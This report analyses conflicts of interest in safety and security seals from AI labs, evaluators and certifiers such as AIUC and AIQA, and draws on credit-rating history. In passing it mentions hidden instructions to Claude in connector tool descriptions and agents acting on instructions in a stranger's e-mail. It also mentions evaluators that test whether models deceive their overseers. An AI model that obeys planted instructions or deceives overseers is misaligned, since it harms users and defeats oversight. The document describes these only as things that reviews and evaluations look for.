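# Conflicts of interest in safety and security seals from AI labs and evaluators

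## What a safety or security seal is, and what AI labs already issue

A safety or security seal is a mark a seller shows buyers as a sign that someone else checked the product and it passed. Examples include the safety mark on a kettle and the "audited" badge at the foot of a software company's website. The certifier is the body that decides whether a product gets the mark, and the applicant is the seller that asks for it.

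Companies that build AI models could issue such marks too, because their models have become good at finding flaws in software. Partners in one programme run by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). A lab could search a product for flaws and, if it found none, let the product carry a lab-branded seal. An evaluator-branded seal carries the name of an organisation that tests AI systems or products and doesn't build leading models itself. In both cases the certifier has a financial interest, in fees or in sales of its model, which can bias its verdicts and keep buyers from learning what they need to know.

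### The gap between seller and buyer

This report uses an invented example throughout, a small company that sells invoicing software. Its customers enter their clients' names and bank details. The company knows how it stores those details, when anyone last reviewed the code, and which bug reports nobody has opened. A customer sees a website and a price, and learns little more from using the product, since software that leaks data usually produces invoices just as well as software that doesn't.

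Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the invoicing products on sale are sound and half leak. A buyer would pay $1,000 a year for a sound one and $400 for a leaky one, but can't tell them apart, so it makes sense to offer at most the average, $700. If a sound product costs its maker $800 a year per customer, the maker loses money on every sale and stops selling it. Only leaky products remain, at $400. Makers of sound products can't solve this by telling buyers their products are sound, because every seller says that.

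A seal fixes this market if sound products can get it and leaky ones can't. A buyer can then offer up to $1,000 for a product that carries it. If the issuer refuses no applicants, the buyer will again offer at most $700, and the price probably includes the cost of the seal.

Sellers know more than buyers, but they don't know everything. The invoicing firm may not know that its login page has a security flaw. An AI audit, meaning a search for flaws that an AI model mainly carries out, can therefore help the seller find flaws to fix as well as inform the buyer. It can be very good at finding flaws without informing the buyer at all, and most of what AI labs offer today is meant to find flaws for the seller to fix.

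### Who does what

The applicant is the firm that pays. An auditor examines its product and writes up the findings, and a certifier reads them and decides whether to grant the seal. The brand owner is the organisation whose name buyers recognise on the mark, and its reputation suffers if sealed products turn out badly. An accreditor checks that auditors or certifiers are fit for the work. For example, CREST accredits firms that do penetration testing, which is attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The buyer relies on the outcome and usually deals with none of these parties.

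Someone also has to define what counts as passing. Averi, founded by former OpenAI staff, wants to set standards for audits of AI models but doesn't plan to perform them, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

One organisation can hold several roles at once. With a lab-branded seal, the lab could be both certifier and brand owner, its model could be the auditor, and there might be no accreditor.

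The calculations below assume that the invoicing firm pays $50,000 a year for its seal, which costs the certifier $30,000 a year to provide. The certifier earns $20,000 a year as long as the firm keeps the seal, and forgoes that income if it refuses the firm or later withdraws the seal. This arrangement, in which the seller pays the certifier that evaluates it, is called applicant-pays.

### Ratings, certificates, attestations and labels

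People use "certified", "audited" and "verified" almost interchangeably, and the marks behind the words differ a lot.

A rating is a grade on a scale. HOL, which runs a catalogue of add-ons for AI assistants, gives listings a trust score and, where its scanner has data, a security score, and warns that a scan does not guarantee safety. Buyers have to decide for themselves what score is acceptable. A rating becomes something like a seal only when someone sets a passing score.

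A certificate records that a product or an organisation met a named standard on a certain date. The best-known certificate in information security, for ISO/IEC 27001, covers how an organisation manages security risks. A firm can hold it and still ship a product with a bad flaw, because certification doesn't require anyone to read the product's code.

An attestation is an auditor's signed opinion on something a company's management asserts. In a SOC 2 Type II report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on whether a company's controls, such as those on who may log in and who approves changes, worked over a period of months. Strictly, companies don't "pass" SOC 2. They get a report, which may list exceptions. Companies put a SOC 2 logo on their websites anyway, but the logo doesn't show whether there were any, so readers have to check the report itself.

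AI labs now mostly issue directory labels, which a marketplace operator puts beside a listing. Other badges look like seals but lack an outside check. For example, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) lets open-source projects certify themselves against its list of good practices, and its *SafeAI* page is the badge page of one such project.

"AI seal" is also ambiguous. It can mean that an AI checked the product, which may be any software, such as the invoicing program, or that the product is itself an AI system. Nemko Digital's AI Trust Mark, for products with AI embedded in them, and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, are of the second kind. The two kinds of seal require different tests. The invoicing program's flaws are in code that an auditor can read line by line, whereas an AI agent with clean code can still do something terrible when a stranger's e-mail instructs it to. Being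 good at one kind of test doesn't show that a certifier is good at the other.

### Anthropic's labels for connectors and plugins

A connector lets Claude use another service, such as a calendar or a project tracker, through a server that the service's developer runs. Anthropic labels connectors as custom, community or verified. A custom connector is one that the user added and Anthropic hasn't reviewed. Anthropic screens community connectors before listing them in its directory but doesn't review them in depth. A verified connector has a checkmark, which means that Anthropic tested its tools for quality and compatibility and that it met the directory policy at the time of the review.

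Anthropic's checklist for developers gives a fair idea of what the reviewers look at. Tools that read data must be separate from tools that change it. Descriptions must match what a tool does and must not contain hidden instructions to Claude. Each tool must return a successful response when Claude calls it properly, and the server must use the developer's own interfaces or ones it may legitimately pass on. Much of this bears on safety, especially the ban on hidden instructions, but none of it involves searching the server's code for vulnerabilities. The review also relies partly on the developer's word, since developers must accept seven policy acknowledgements when they submit to Anthropic.

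A developer can't apply for the checkmark. Every submission goes through an automatic scan and by default becomes a Community listing. An automatic assessment then picks out listings that look highly useful to Claude users for a closer, slower review, in which reviewers run each tool. Without applications there is no application fee, so reviewers aren't tempted to please a paying applicant. But a missing checkmark is hard to interpret, since a Community connector may have failed the closer review or may never have had one because too few people wanted it.

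Anthropic has narrowed its description of Verified connectors. In June 2026, its *Connector verification* page described them as reviewed "for quality and security", and in July its *Connectors directory* page still listed security first. By October, the directory page said "Verification isn't a security audit." The current text also states that the developer controls the tools and can change them after the review. The checkmark looks the same, so anyone who learned its meaning in June now has an inflated idea of it. In July the label did not affect how a connector worked, but now some features, such as websites embedded in the chat, are available only to Verified listings.

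Some outsiders overstate what these labels mean. Software vendor Tallyfy's guide *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory* equates acceptance into the directory with being "verified by Anthropic". Under Anthropic's current rules, an accepted connector gets a Community label and a reminder to users that nobody has reviewed the connector in depth.

A plugin bundles connectors, tools and skills (written instructions that Claude loads for a particular task) into one download. The most popular one in the directory has over 1.1 million installs. All submissions get a basic automated review, and Anthropic says those with an "Anthropic Verified" badge had an additional review for quality and safety. On the same page, Anthropic acknowledges that there are limits to what it can review and warns that community plugins may install third-party software that could be malicious.

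Anthropic scans each new version of a plugin before it goes live, including for security. A version can pass, fail, or be held for human review, and a developer can appeal a refusal. If an update fails the security scan, later versions are also held until a reviewer clears the plugin. These controls are considerably tighter than those for connectors, mostly because a plugin version is a fixed set of files that Anthropic can check once and then distribute, while a connector runs on someone else's server and can change at any time. Plugins can also load remote servers, though, so part of a plugin may still change after approval.

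### Admission to the Cyber Verification Program

Security vendors advertise their acceptance into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program more eagerly than any other seal, though it isn't meant as one. Anthropic's strongest models block a lot of security work by default, because a request to prove that a flaw is exploitable looks much the same from a defender as from an attacker. The program relaxes these blocks for customers Anthropic has vetted. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers: Defense Access, Red Team Access for those who attack systems with permission, and Specialized Access for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids.

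According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants for Defense Access must verify their identity, describe their security work and attest to certain controls on their accounts. An individual can qualify with a photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires more, such as evidence of the team's earlier work. An in-house team must also prove that its company has a security programme, for which a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report is enough. When a team uses one of these documents, its admission relies partly on another credential and inherits that credential's weaknesses.

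All of this bears on whether Anthropic can safely let a customer use the model for risky work, not on whether the customer's own product is good or secure. One member has posted its approval message online, Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). In the message, which doesn't mention any product, Anthropic tells the member that it has adjusted the safeguards on one account for the uses the member described, and that it may revoke this change.

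Vendors have publicised their admission to these programmes. Cycode, which sells software security tools, writes that verified access strengthens its platform "across the board". ArmorCode (2026) issued a press release on its admission. Escape announced on consecutive days that it had joined OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and then Anthropic's. In *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program*, the vendor calls the vetting "an independent read on how we operate, not a marketing badge" and a useful signal for people comparing vendors, but concedes that admission doesn't prove one product better than another.

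These claims have some truth to them, since a vendor whose researchers can use the model without constant refusals may well build a better scanner. But model access is only one input to the scanner. By default, the approval covers only work on the member's own systems. A vendor that wants to use its access to serve customers needs a separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic asks what the product does, who uses it and how customers interact with the model.

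A buyer can't easily check any of it. According to a longer version of *Secure.com Joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*, the programme has no official public roster, so Secure.com compiled its own list from vendors' announcements. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, and refused applicants can reapply after seven days, but vendors are unlikely to announce that they were refused or that their access was reduced or withdrawn. Announcements from before October also predate the tiers. The words "verified member" don't show today's reader whether a firm got two days' scrutiny or a review in which the US government took part.

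### OpenAI's directory

OpenAI similarly screens plugins for the directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI requires every bundled skill to pass safety and security scans, which can take up to two hours, and the publisher to have a verified identity. Plugins that connect to a server also need proof that the developer controls the domain, a successful scan of the server's tools, and exactly five positive and three negative test cases. Reviewers use the verified identity to confirm that the name, website and privacy policy in the listing belong to the publisher, according to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*. OpenAI calls its guidelines the minimum standard for staying in the directory.

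A listing like this means that the plugin met a minimum standard and that the publisher is who it claims to be. Knowing the publisher's identity is useful, if only because someone can be held responsible, but it doesn't show that the publisher is careful.

### Does any lab sell an "audited by our model" seal?

As of early December 2026, no AI lab appears to sell a general seal certifying that its model audited a piece of software and that the software passed. The invoicing firm could buy an audit from Anthropic today, but it would not get a seal.

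The audit side is well developed. Claude Security, which Anthropic introduced in April (*Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026), scans a company's code and returns each finding with a confidence rating, an estimate of severity, steps to reproduce it and a proposed fix. Customers can export the results to their audit systems but get nothing to show a buyer. OSS Scanner, which Anthropic (2026) launched in October, gives open-source projects free regular scans by Anthropic's strongest models. If a project opts in, its maintainers receive model-written reports that no human has reviewed, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (2026).

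The closest thing to a verdict is Anthropic's scan for business customers, described in *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. When someone in a company uploads a third-party skill or plugin, Claude reads it and, on its own, rates it pass, warn or fail within a minute or two. A fail blocks the upload unless an administrator overrides it. A pass produces no message, and the skill installs. The result stays inside the customer's organisation, so the skill's developer can't advertise it. The scan checks only whether someone built the skill to misuse its access, so a carelessly written skill can pass if it isn't malicious.

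The parts of a lab-branded seal all exist, but no lab has put them together. Others have already tried out the wording. On a directory of skills, an outside firm's label on Anthropic's own claude-api skill reads "Audited by Gen Agent Trust Hub" and gives a pass, a date and a risk level of "SAFE" (Gen Agent Trust Hub, *claude-api*, 2026). Martin, of the Sydney firm Medware Solutions, has published his own proposal for a "Claude Certified" scheme, which is not an Anthropic product. Firms would assess themselves for the entry tier and receive a badge on completion. He describes the scheme as "simultaneously a trust mark for buyers and an insurmountable moat for Anthropic", and counts it as a strength that the higher tiers would make leaving more costly for certified firms.

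## Mapping who gains when a product passes

A lab that combined those parts would earn from a pass in more ways than the fee. Finding them all means listing what each party involved in the verdict, including whoever owns or funds the certifier, gains or loses in three cases: the product passes, the product fails, or the product passes and later harms its buyers. People tend to skip the last case, which is where a certifier's reasons to be strict should appear.

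### A lab's interests

The lab's fee is the easiest gain to map. In the invented example of the invoicing firm, the lab keeps $20,000 a year after costs if the firm passes and nothing if it fails.

The lab may also sell the applicant its model. Suppose the invoicing firm runs its customer support on that model, the account earns the lab $60,000 a year, and the firm would move the account to a rival if it failed its audit. A refusal then costs the lab $80,000 a year, and the $60,000 from the model account does not appear in the seal's accounts. If the lab sells security tools, it can also gain from a failed audit, because the firm has an obvious reason to buy the scanner that found its flaws. The lab may earn most when a firm fails, buys the scanner and then passes. Buyers of the firm's product can benefit because the firm does fix something, but the lab ends up judging repairs made with its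 own product, much as it does when its model wrote the original code.

Investments can outweigh both. If the lab owned 5% of an invoicing company worth $20 million, and the seal raised the company's value by 10%, the lab's stake would gain $100,000, five times the yearly margin on the seal. Executives can have the same interest through personal holdings, which are harder for outsiders to find.

A lab that runs a directory wants good products in it, even if it charges no application fee. Anthropic charges none for its Verified checkmark, but it gives closer review to the connectors that look most useful to Claude users, and those are the ones it would least like to turn away. This creates a temptation to be lenient, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has ever given in.

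A lab's reputation for safety gives it a reason to issue many seals as well as a reason to issue good ones. A lab that presents itself as careful loses something when a product carrying its name leaks bank details, and labs would probably say this keeps them honest. But every seal in circulation also advertises the lab as a judge of safety, whether or not it judged well. Reputation therefore favours strictness only if somebody notices the bad seals.

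### When a lenient verdict pays

A rough calculation combines these factors. Let *G* be the yearly income a certifier loses by refusing an applicant, *D* the damage to its brand if the public blames it for a bad product, and *p* the chance that a lenient pass leads to such blame within the year. Passing an applicant that deserves to fail makes money when *G* is greater than *p* × *D*, so the break-even value of *p* is *G* / *D*.

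| Certifier | Lost by refusing, per year | Damage if blamed | Break-even chance of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator that earns only the fee | $20,000 | $5 million | 0.4% |
| Lab that also sells the applicant its model | $80,000 | $5 million | 1.6% |
| The same lab with a more valuable brand | $80,000 | $50 million | 0.16% |

If their brands are worth the same, the lab has four times as much reason to be lenient as the evaluator. If the lab has ten times as much to lose, it becomes the safer of the two, because even a one-in-five-hundred chance of blame is enough to make refusal its better choice. This is a decent argument for lab-branded seals.

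The argument depends on *p*, though, which is the chance that the product fails badly and people connect the failure to the certifier. If a leaky invoicing program has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the evaluator has reason to be strict only if people trace more than 8% of such breaches to it. The lab's threshold is 32% if blame would cost it $5 million and 3.2% if blame would cost it $50 million.

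Those shares may be unrealistic, because news of a leak at an invoicing firm will name the invoicing firm. For blame to reach the certifier, someone has to notice that the product carried a seal, work out that the flaw was already there during the audit, check that the audit covered that part of the product, and then get people to care. The certifier knows most of this and has no reason to volunteer it. If nobody does the work, *p* is zero, and so is the expected loss, whether $50 million or $5 million is at stake. A famous brand therefore restrains a certifier only as far as outsiders can match failures to seals, and they can't do that without a public list of what it sealed and when. Secure.com found no official roster of members of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and outsiders could hardly count the failures under a seal run that way.

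These numbers are crude, partly because the $80,000 assumes that every refused applicant also drops the lab's model. Most of them probably wouldn't, since switching is a nuisance. If only a quarter did, the expected loss from a refusal would be $35,000 and the break-even chance at $5 million would fall to 0.7%, which makes the lab's conflict of interest look smaller.

Every certifier has a stronger incentive to be lenient when it handles more applicants, because it can lose most of its reputation only once. The table misses this because it treats each applicant separately. An evaluator that passes 250 undeserving applicants earns $5 million from them in a year, as much as the scandal would cost, so it breaks even even if exposure is certain. The lab with the $50 million brand breaks even at 625 applicants. Real damage probably grows with the number of bad seals, which would weaken this effect,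 but reputation is still a weaker check on a certifier that plans to issue thousands of seals than on one that issues ten.

### How METR, Apollo Research and Gray Swan support themselves

Organisations that evaluate AI systems don't usually have a model to sell, so they avoid some of the labs' conflicts of interest. They have others, which depend a lot on who pays them.

METR is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI agents for signs that their developers could lose control of them. It is funded by donations from The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and many others, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, so its fee entry is blank, and it can't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments raised over six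 months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

METR does accept access from labs, along with what it describes as "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. By withdrawing both, a lab could harm METR seriously without cutting its funding. Access also comes with conditions. For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, but the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared. METR's earlier work was more restricted. It has asked people not to consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to publish its findings and lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Evaluators rarely turn down credit like that, and it counts in METR's favour.

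Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), staff sort information, including on lab relationships and funding, into six levels of secrecy, and only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing. There's a good reason for this, but it means that an outsider can't always tell which lab METR depends on at a given moment. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI trends, discloses more about its funding. Its *Funders* page lists donations of $70,000 or more with dates and amounts, such as $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, while METR's list gives only names. The amounts matter because an evaluator can also lean towards a donor, and a donor who worries about AI may prefer alarming findings to reassuring ones.

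Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. According to its 2025 document *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, it generally asks the companies it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses work where payment depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation.

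These are good rules, but banning outcome-based fees doesn't remove a certifier's interest in passing a product. The invoicing firm pays its $50,000 whatever the verdict, but it probably won't pay another $50,000 next year if the certifier refuses it this year. Apollo's rules also predate a change in its business. It began on philanthropy, including the $2,178,700 in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*, and in January 2026 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It has raised a seed round and now sells tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with companies at the forefront of building or using them (Apollo Research, 2026). Some of those companies may be ones it evaluates, and its four published rules cover grants and investments but not product sales. Apollo does keep its product team separate from research, and it has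 set aside board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. It had filled one of those seats by January.

Gray Swan, a security company that came out of Carnegie Mellon University, is the most commercial of these organisations. According to *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta use the company's platform, and it has over 20 customers and $40 million in new investment. Its product Shade attacks a customer's AI systems to find weaknesses, and its product Cygnal blocks the kind of behaviour that Shade finds. Gray Swan therefore gains when a test finds problems, so with ordinary business customers it is probably biased towards finding too much. With the labs it may be biased towards finding too little, because its main selling point is that 11 recent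 system cards, the reports that labs publish about a new model's tests, cite its work, and the labs decide what goes into those reports.

Board seats belong on the list too. Gray Swan's cofounder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. The funding announcement names OpenAI as a customer and quotes Kolter but leaves out his board seat. If Gray Swan put its own seal on an OpenAI product, a buyer would want to know about the board seat before learning anything about the test.

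People also move between these organisations. METR's founder, Barnes, points out in *Quick takes* that METR competes directly with labs for staff. An evaluator's employee may well hope to work at a lab later, or hold shares in one from an earlier job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't rely on the company being audited. Its coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo and AIUC, so at least some people inside these organisations recognise the problem.

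### AIUC-1, where one company holds most of the roles

The certificate for AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, is probably the best available test of whether a certifier can have a financial reason to be strict. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote the standard, launched it in 2025, and accredits the auditors. Schellman (2026), the first of those auditors, announced an arrangement in which it gathers evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. AIUC also earns money on insurance for the agents that pass. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs bought the first such policy after its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

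Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC raised a $15 million seed round and that its investors included Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and its cofounder Rajiv Dattani was METR's chief operating officer. Many agents run on Anthropic's models, so Mann gains a little through both AIUC and Anthropic when companies feel safe deploying agents. These gains are surely trivial next to a founder's stake in Anthropic, but a buyer comparing agents built on rival models should know about them.

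Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* is the most useful criticism. Zeltser, who works in cybersecurity and has followed compliance certificates for years, notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the seller decides which agent to submit and with which tools. The seller also chooses the auditor, and auditors want repeat business. Zeltser's biggest worry is that AIUC earns money at nearly every stage, which resembles bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings. The security researcher Zack Korman has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC would have difficulty disputing the comparison, because TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the company modelled its standard partly on Moody's ratings.

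AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business solves this problem, because AIUC loses money if the agents it certifies cause losses. Unlike an ordinary auditor, it therefore has this reason to fail bad agents. Kvist often compares this with car safety, where insurers built crash-test standards. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, the founders present standards, audits and insurance as one system for building confidence in AI.

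The reply depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears, and that share looks small. Car insurers pay claims out of their own money, but according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs, prices and sells policies on behalf of a licensed insurer (Mindgard names Beazley as a partner), which pays the claims. AIUC keeps a commission on each premium, and possibly an extra commission if claims across all its policies stay low. Mindgard relies on media reports for some of this and sells AI testing itself, but its account fits TBPN Digest's report that traditional insurers back the policy.

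Mindgard gives no commission rates, so the figures here are invented. In this example, AIUC makes $20,000 on a certificate and $10,000 in commission on the policy that follows, and gets a $100,000 bonus in any year when claims stay low. If it fails a risky agent, it gives up $30,000. If it passes the agent, the insurance puts only the bonus at risk, so AIUC makes more on average by passing it unless the agent raises the chance of losing the bonus by more than 30 percentage points. If AIUC had to pay a $1 million claim itself, it would do better to refuse any agent that raised the chance of a claim by more than 3 percentage points. With these figures, the commission makes a pass more attractive and the bonus does little to offset it.

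A better argument for AIUC is that the licensed insurer, a well-informed outsider, has its own money at stake and so has a reason to check AIUC's tests. If certified agents keep producing claims, the insurer can end the partnership, and AIUC would lose a whole line of business. AIUC is also easy to blame because it is involved in almost every step. But companies don't have to buy the insurance once they have the certificate. An uninsured agent can't produce a claim, however much harm it does, and a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether an agent is insured.

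AIUC could answer most of this by publishing how much of each claim it bears and how many certified agents carry a policy. In the meantime, it seems right to follow Zeltser's advice, which is to treat the report as useful evidence that somebody tested the agent and to check which agent, tools and model versions it covered.

### The AIQA product seal

AIQA Global, a Chicago firm that scores how well companies manage their use of AI, launched a Certified Product Seal on 5 November 2026. AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) presents the seal as a way for buyers to judge a product's AI. AIQA calls itself the first independent firm to rate AI governance. It is independent in one sense, since its business is ratings and it has no AI model to promote.

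AIQA's clients are the organisations it scores. *A Scoring System for AI Governance and Accountability* (Shashoua, 2026) reports that Vedder, the first law firm to sign up, wanted guidance and a way to show its own clients that it governs AI well. AIQA also has an agreement with SecureSky, a security company, to which it can refer clients whose assessments turn up security problems. It hopes eventually to publish "shadow" ratings of every listed company from public documents, and a company with a poor shadow rating would have a reason to pay for a full assessment. AIQA is also developing a stock index that picks companies by the quality of their AI governance (AIQA Global, 2026), so its verdicts could one day affect its own clients' share prices. Its chief operating officer also leads its dealings with insurers (AIQA Global, 2026).

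In *AI Washing*, Malackowski, Hudson and Womack disclose that James Malackowski is both a cofounder of AIQA and an executive at J.S. Held, a consultancy whose staff help clients put AI governance metrics into practice. The disclosure is clear, but a buyer who reads only the seal wouldn't see it.

AIUC stands to lose at least some commission when a product it certified goes wrong. But AIQA's launch release for its scores disclaims any assurance about future performance or risk outcomes, so the only thing AIQA clearly has at stake is its name, which is seven months old. AIQA also designed its assessments so that clients needn't show outsiders the details of their models or training data, which makes a score easier to sell but leaves AIQA less able to discover that a product is bad. AIQA has published principles for trustworthy assurance, including independence, and says that anyone relying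 on a provider's results should judge the provider by them. Those principles apply to AIQA's own seal too.

### When a lab rates its own model

At the far end of the scale, a lab judges its own product by its own rules. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown flaws without human supervision. State of AI's *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) points out that OpenAI wrote the framework, set the threshold, built a benchmark, ran the evaluation and announced the result. The case shows how the calculation changes when the certifier and the applicant are the same company, though the rating isn't a seal because only the seller did the checking.

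When OpenAI evaluates its own model, a refusal would cost it the income from the whole model instead of one customer's $80,000. But responsibility would also be easy to trace if the model did serious damage, because everyone would know who made it and who declared it fit to release. A lab therefore has a stronger reason to be careful with its own model than with a customer's invoicing program, and a much stronger reason to pass it.

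The direction of the bias is also less obvious than State of AI suggests. The "Critical" rating brought restrictions, such as offering the model's offensive abilities first to vetted companies, and a lab that only wanted to please itself would have chosen a lower one. Still, a security company reading that a model can break into a hardened operating system may well take it as an advertisement. The verdict that really favours OpenAI is its own decision that its safeguards were good enough, which it based partly on a refusal rate of 91.5% on dangerous cybersecurity requests. The US government reviewed the model's cybersecurity risks before release, but that review doesn't give buyers a report they can rely on.

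State of AI compares this with SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and the payment-card standard PCI DSS. In all three, one outside body writes the rules, another applies them, someone vouches for the second body, and the buyer gets a document. The comparison describes these roles accurately, but it goes too far in claiming that the accounting firm behind a SOC 2 report has no stake in the result. The company under audit chooses and pays that firm, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened SOC 2's credibility. Separating the roles stops sellers from grading themselves, but it doesn't remove the auditor's interest in being hired again.

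State of AI suggests that buyers who need assurance now ask the lab which outside party has examined its rating and request that party's signed report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It also suggests a contract term requiring the lab to give written notice before changing its framework. OpenAI was rewriting its framework while it was bringing GPT-6 Astra to customers.

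## What happened when bond issuers paid for their own credit ratings

AIUC modelled its standard partly on Moody's, the credit rating agency, and the best evidence on how charging applicants affects verdicts also comes from credit ratings. Economists have spent decades checking whether agencies favour the companies that pay them. They can check because a bond has a public price, a date and often more than one rating, and because it is eventually either repaid or not.

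A credit rating is an agency's opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses letter grades from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB down to D, for default, with plus and minus signs that divide them into finer steps called notches. Bonds rated BBB- or better count as investment grade. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) cites S&P figures in which 0.51% of BBB borrowers defaulted within three years, compared with 1.17% of those one notch lower, at BBB-. Investors therefore demand a higher yield, or return, on bonds with lower grades, so issuers with good grades pay less to borrow.

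Moody's published its first ratings in 1909. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they gave investors useful information even though no regulation relied on them. Investors paid for ratings for the next sixty years. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, an arrangement known as issuer-pays, and S&P followed in July 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share a ratings manual that only one of them had bought.

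Between 1971 and 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US securities markets, also created a category of recognised agencies whose grades its rules could refer to. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021) describes this history. Agencies gained both paying issuers and official standing within about five years, so it is hard to tell which change affected their later behaviour.

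### Inflating a grade to win the fee

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled how an agency comes to overstate a bond's quality in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2009). In their model, the agency examines an issuer's bond, learns whether it looks good or bad, and proposes a grade. If the issuer likes the grade, it pays the fee and publishes the grade. Otherwise, the agency earns nothing. Some investors take a published grade at face value, while others allow for the agency's interest in the fee. When a bond with a top grade defaults, investors lose trust in the agency, and it loses future business.

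Suppose, with invented numbers, that a top grade on a bad bond would let the issuer raise an extra $2 million from trusting investors. The issuer might pay the agency $1 million for that grade, but would pay nothing for an honest low one. If the bond has a 10% chance of defaulting, and a default would cost the agency $8 million in lost business, inflating the grade costs the agency $800,000 on average and brings in $1 million. With half as many trusting investors, the issuer might pay only $500,000 for the false grade, and the agency would do better to be honest. The break-even calculation for a lenient seal works the same way once buyers are included, because a false seal is worth more to the applicant when more buyers believe it.

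Bolton and colleagues conclude that agencies inflate ratings more when more investors are trusting and when the agencies expect less damage to their reputation. They therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms than in recessions. They find that two competing agencies can serve investors worse than one, because the issuer can approach both and buy whichever grade it prefers. They propose that issuers pay before seeing the grade and that agencies publish every grade they produce.

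### Shopping among honest agencies

Ratings shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for ratings and uses only the most favourable one, misleads investors even when every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp model agencies whose forecasts are right on average and let issuers choose among them. The published rating is then too high, because the issuer picks the agency whose error was in its favour.

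The size of the overstatement depends on how much the agencies disagree. The table shows the average overstatement in notches, assuming each agency's error is independent and follows a bell curve.

| Agencies asked | Simple bond (typical error of a quarter notch) | Complex product (typical error of two notches) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 2.3 |

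An issuer of a simple bond gains only about a seventh of a notch by asking a second agency for a rating, while an issuer of a complex product gains nearly two notches by getting three opinions. Skreta and Veldkamp use this difference to explain why issuer-paid ratings, which began in the 1970s, caused visible trouble only in the 2000s. They argue that issuers had by then started to sell assets so complicated that honest agencies could value them very differently.

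Ratings shopping is hard to detect because no agency has done anything wrong. An inspector who read one agency's files would find careful work. Only someone who could see the ratings the issuer didn't use would notice the shopping.

### When reputation restrains an agency

Rating agencies usually reply that lax grades would put their reputation at too much risk. Using a formal model, *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) found that this defence holds only when a large enough share of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products bring in most of the money, the agency is too lax at least some of the time. Once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings, because a strong reputation makes false grades believable.

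The mix of a rating agency's income affects whether leniency is profitable. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency earns $100 million a year and would lose all of it if its leniency were exposed. If $10 million comes from complex products and leniency on them would add $5 million, leniency is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 5%. If $80 million comes from complex products and leniency would add $40 million, it is profitable at any chance below 40%. The agency's total income and reputation are the same in both cases.

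### Ordinary corporate bonds

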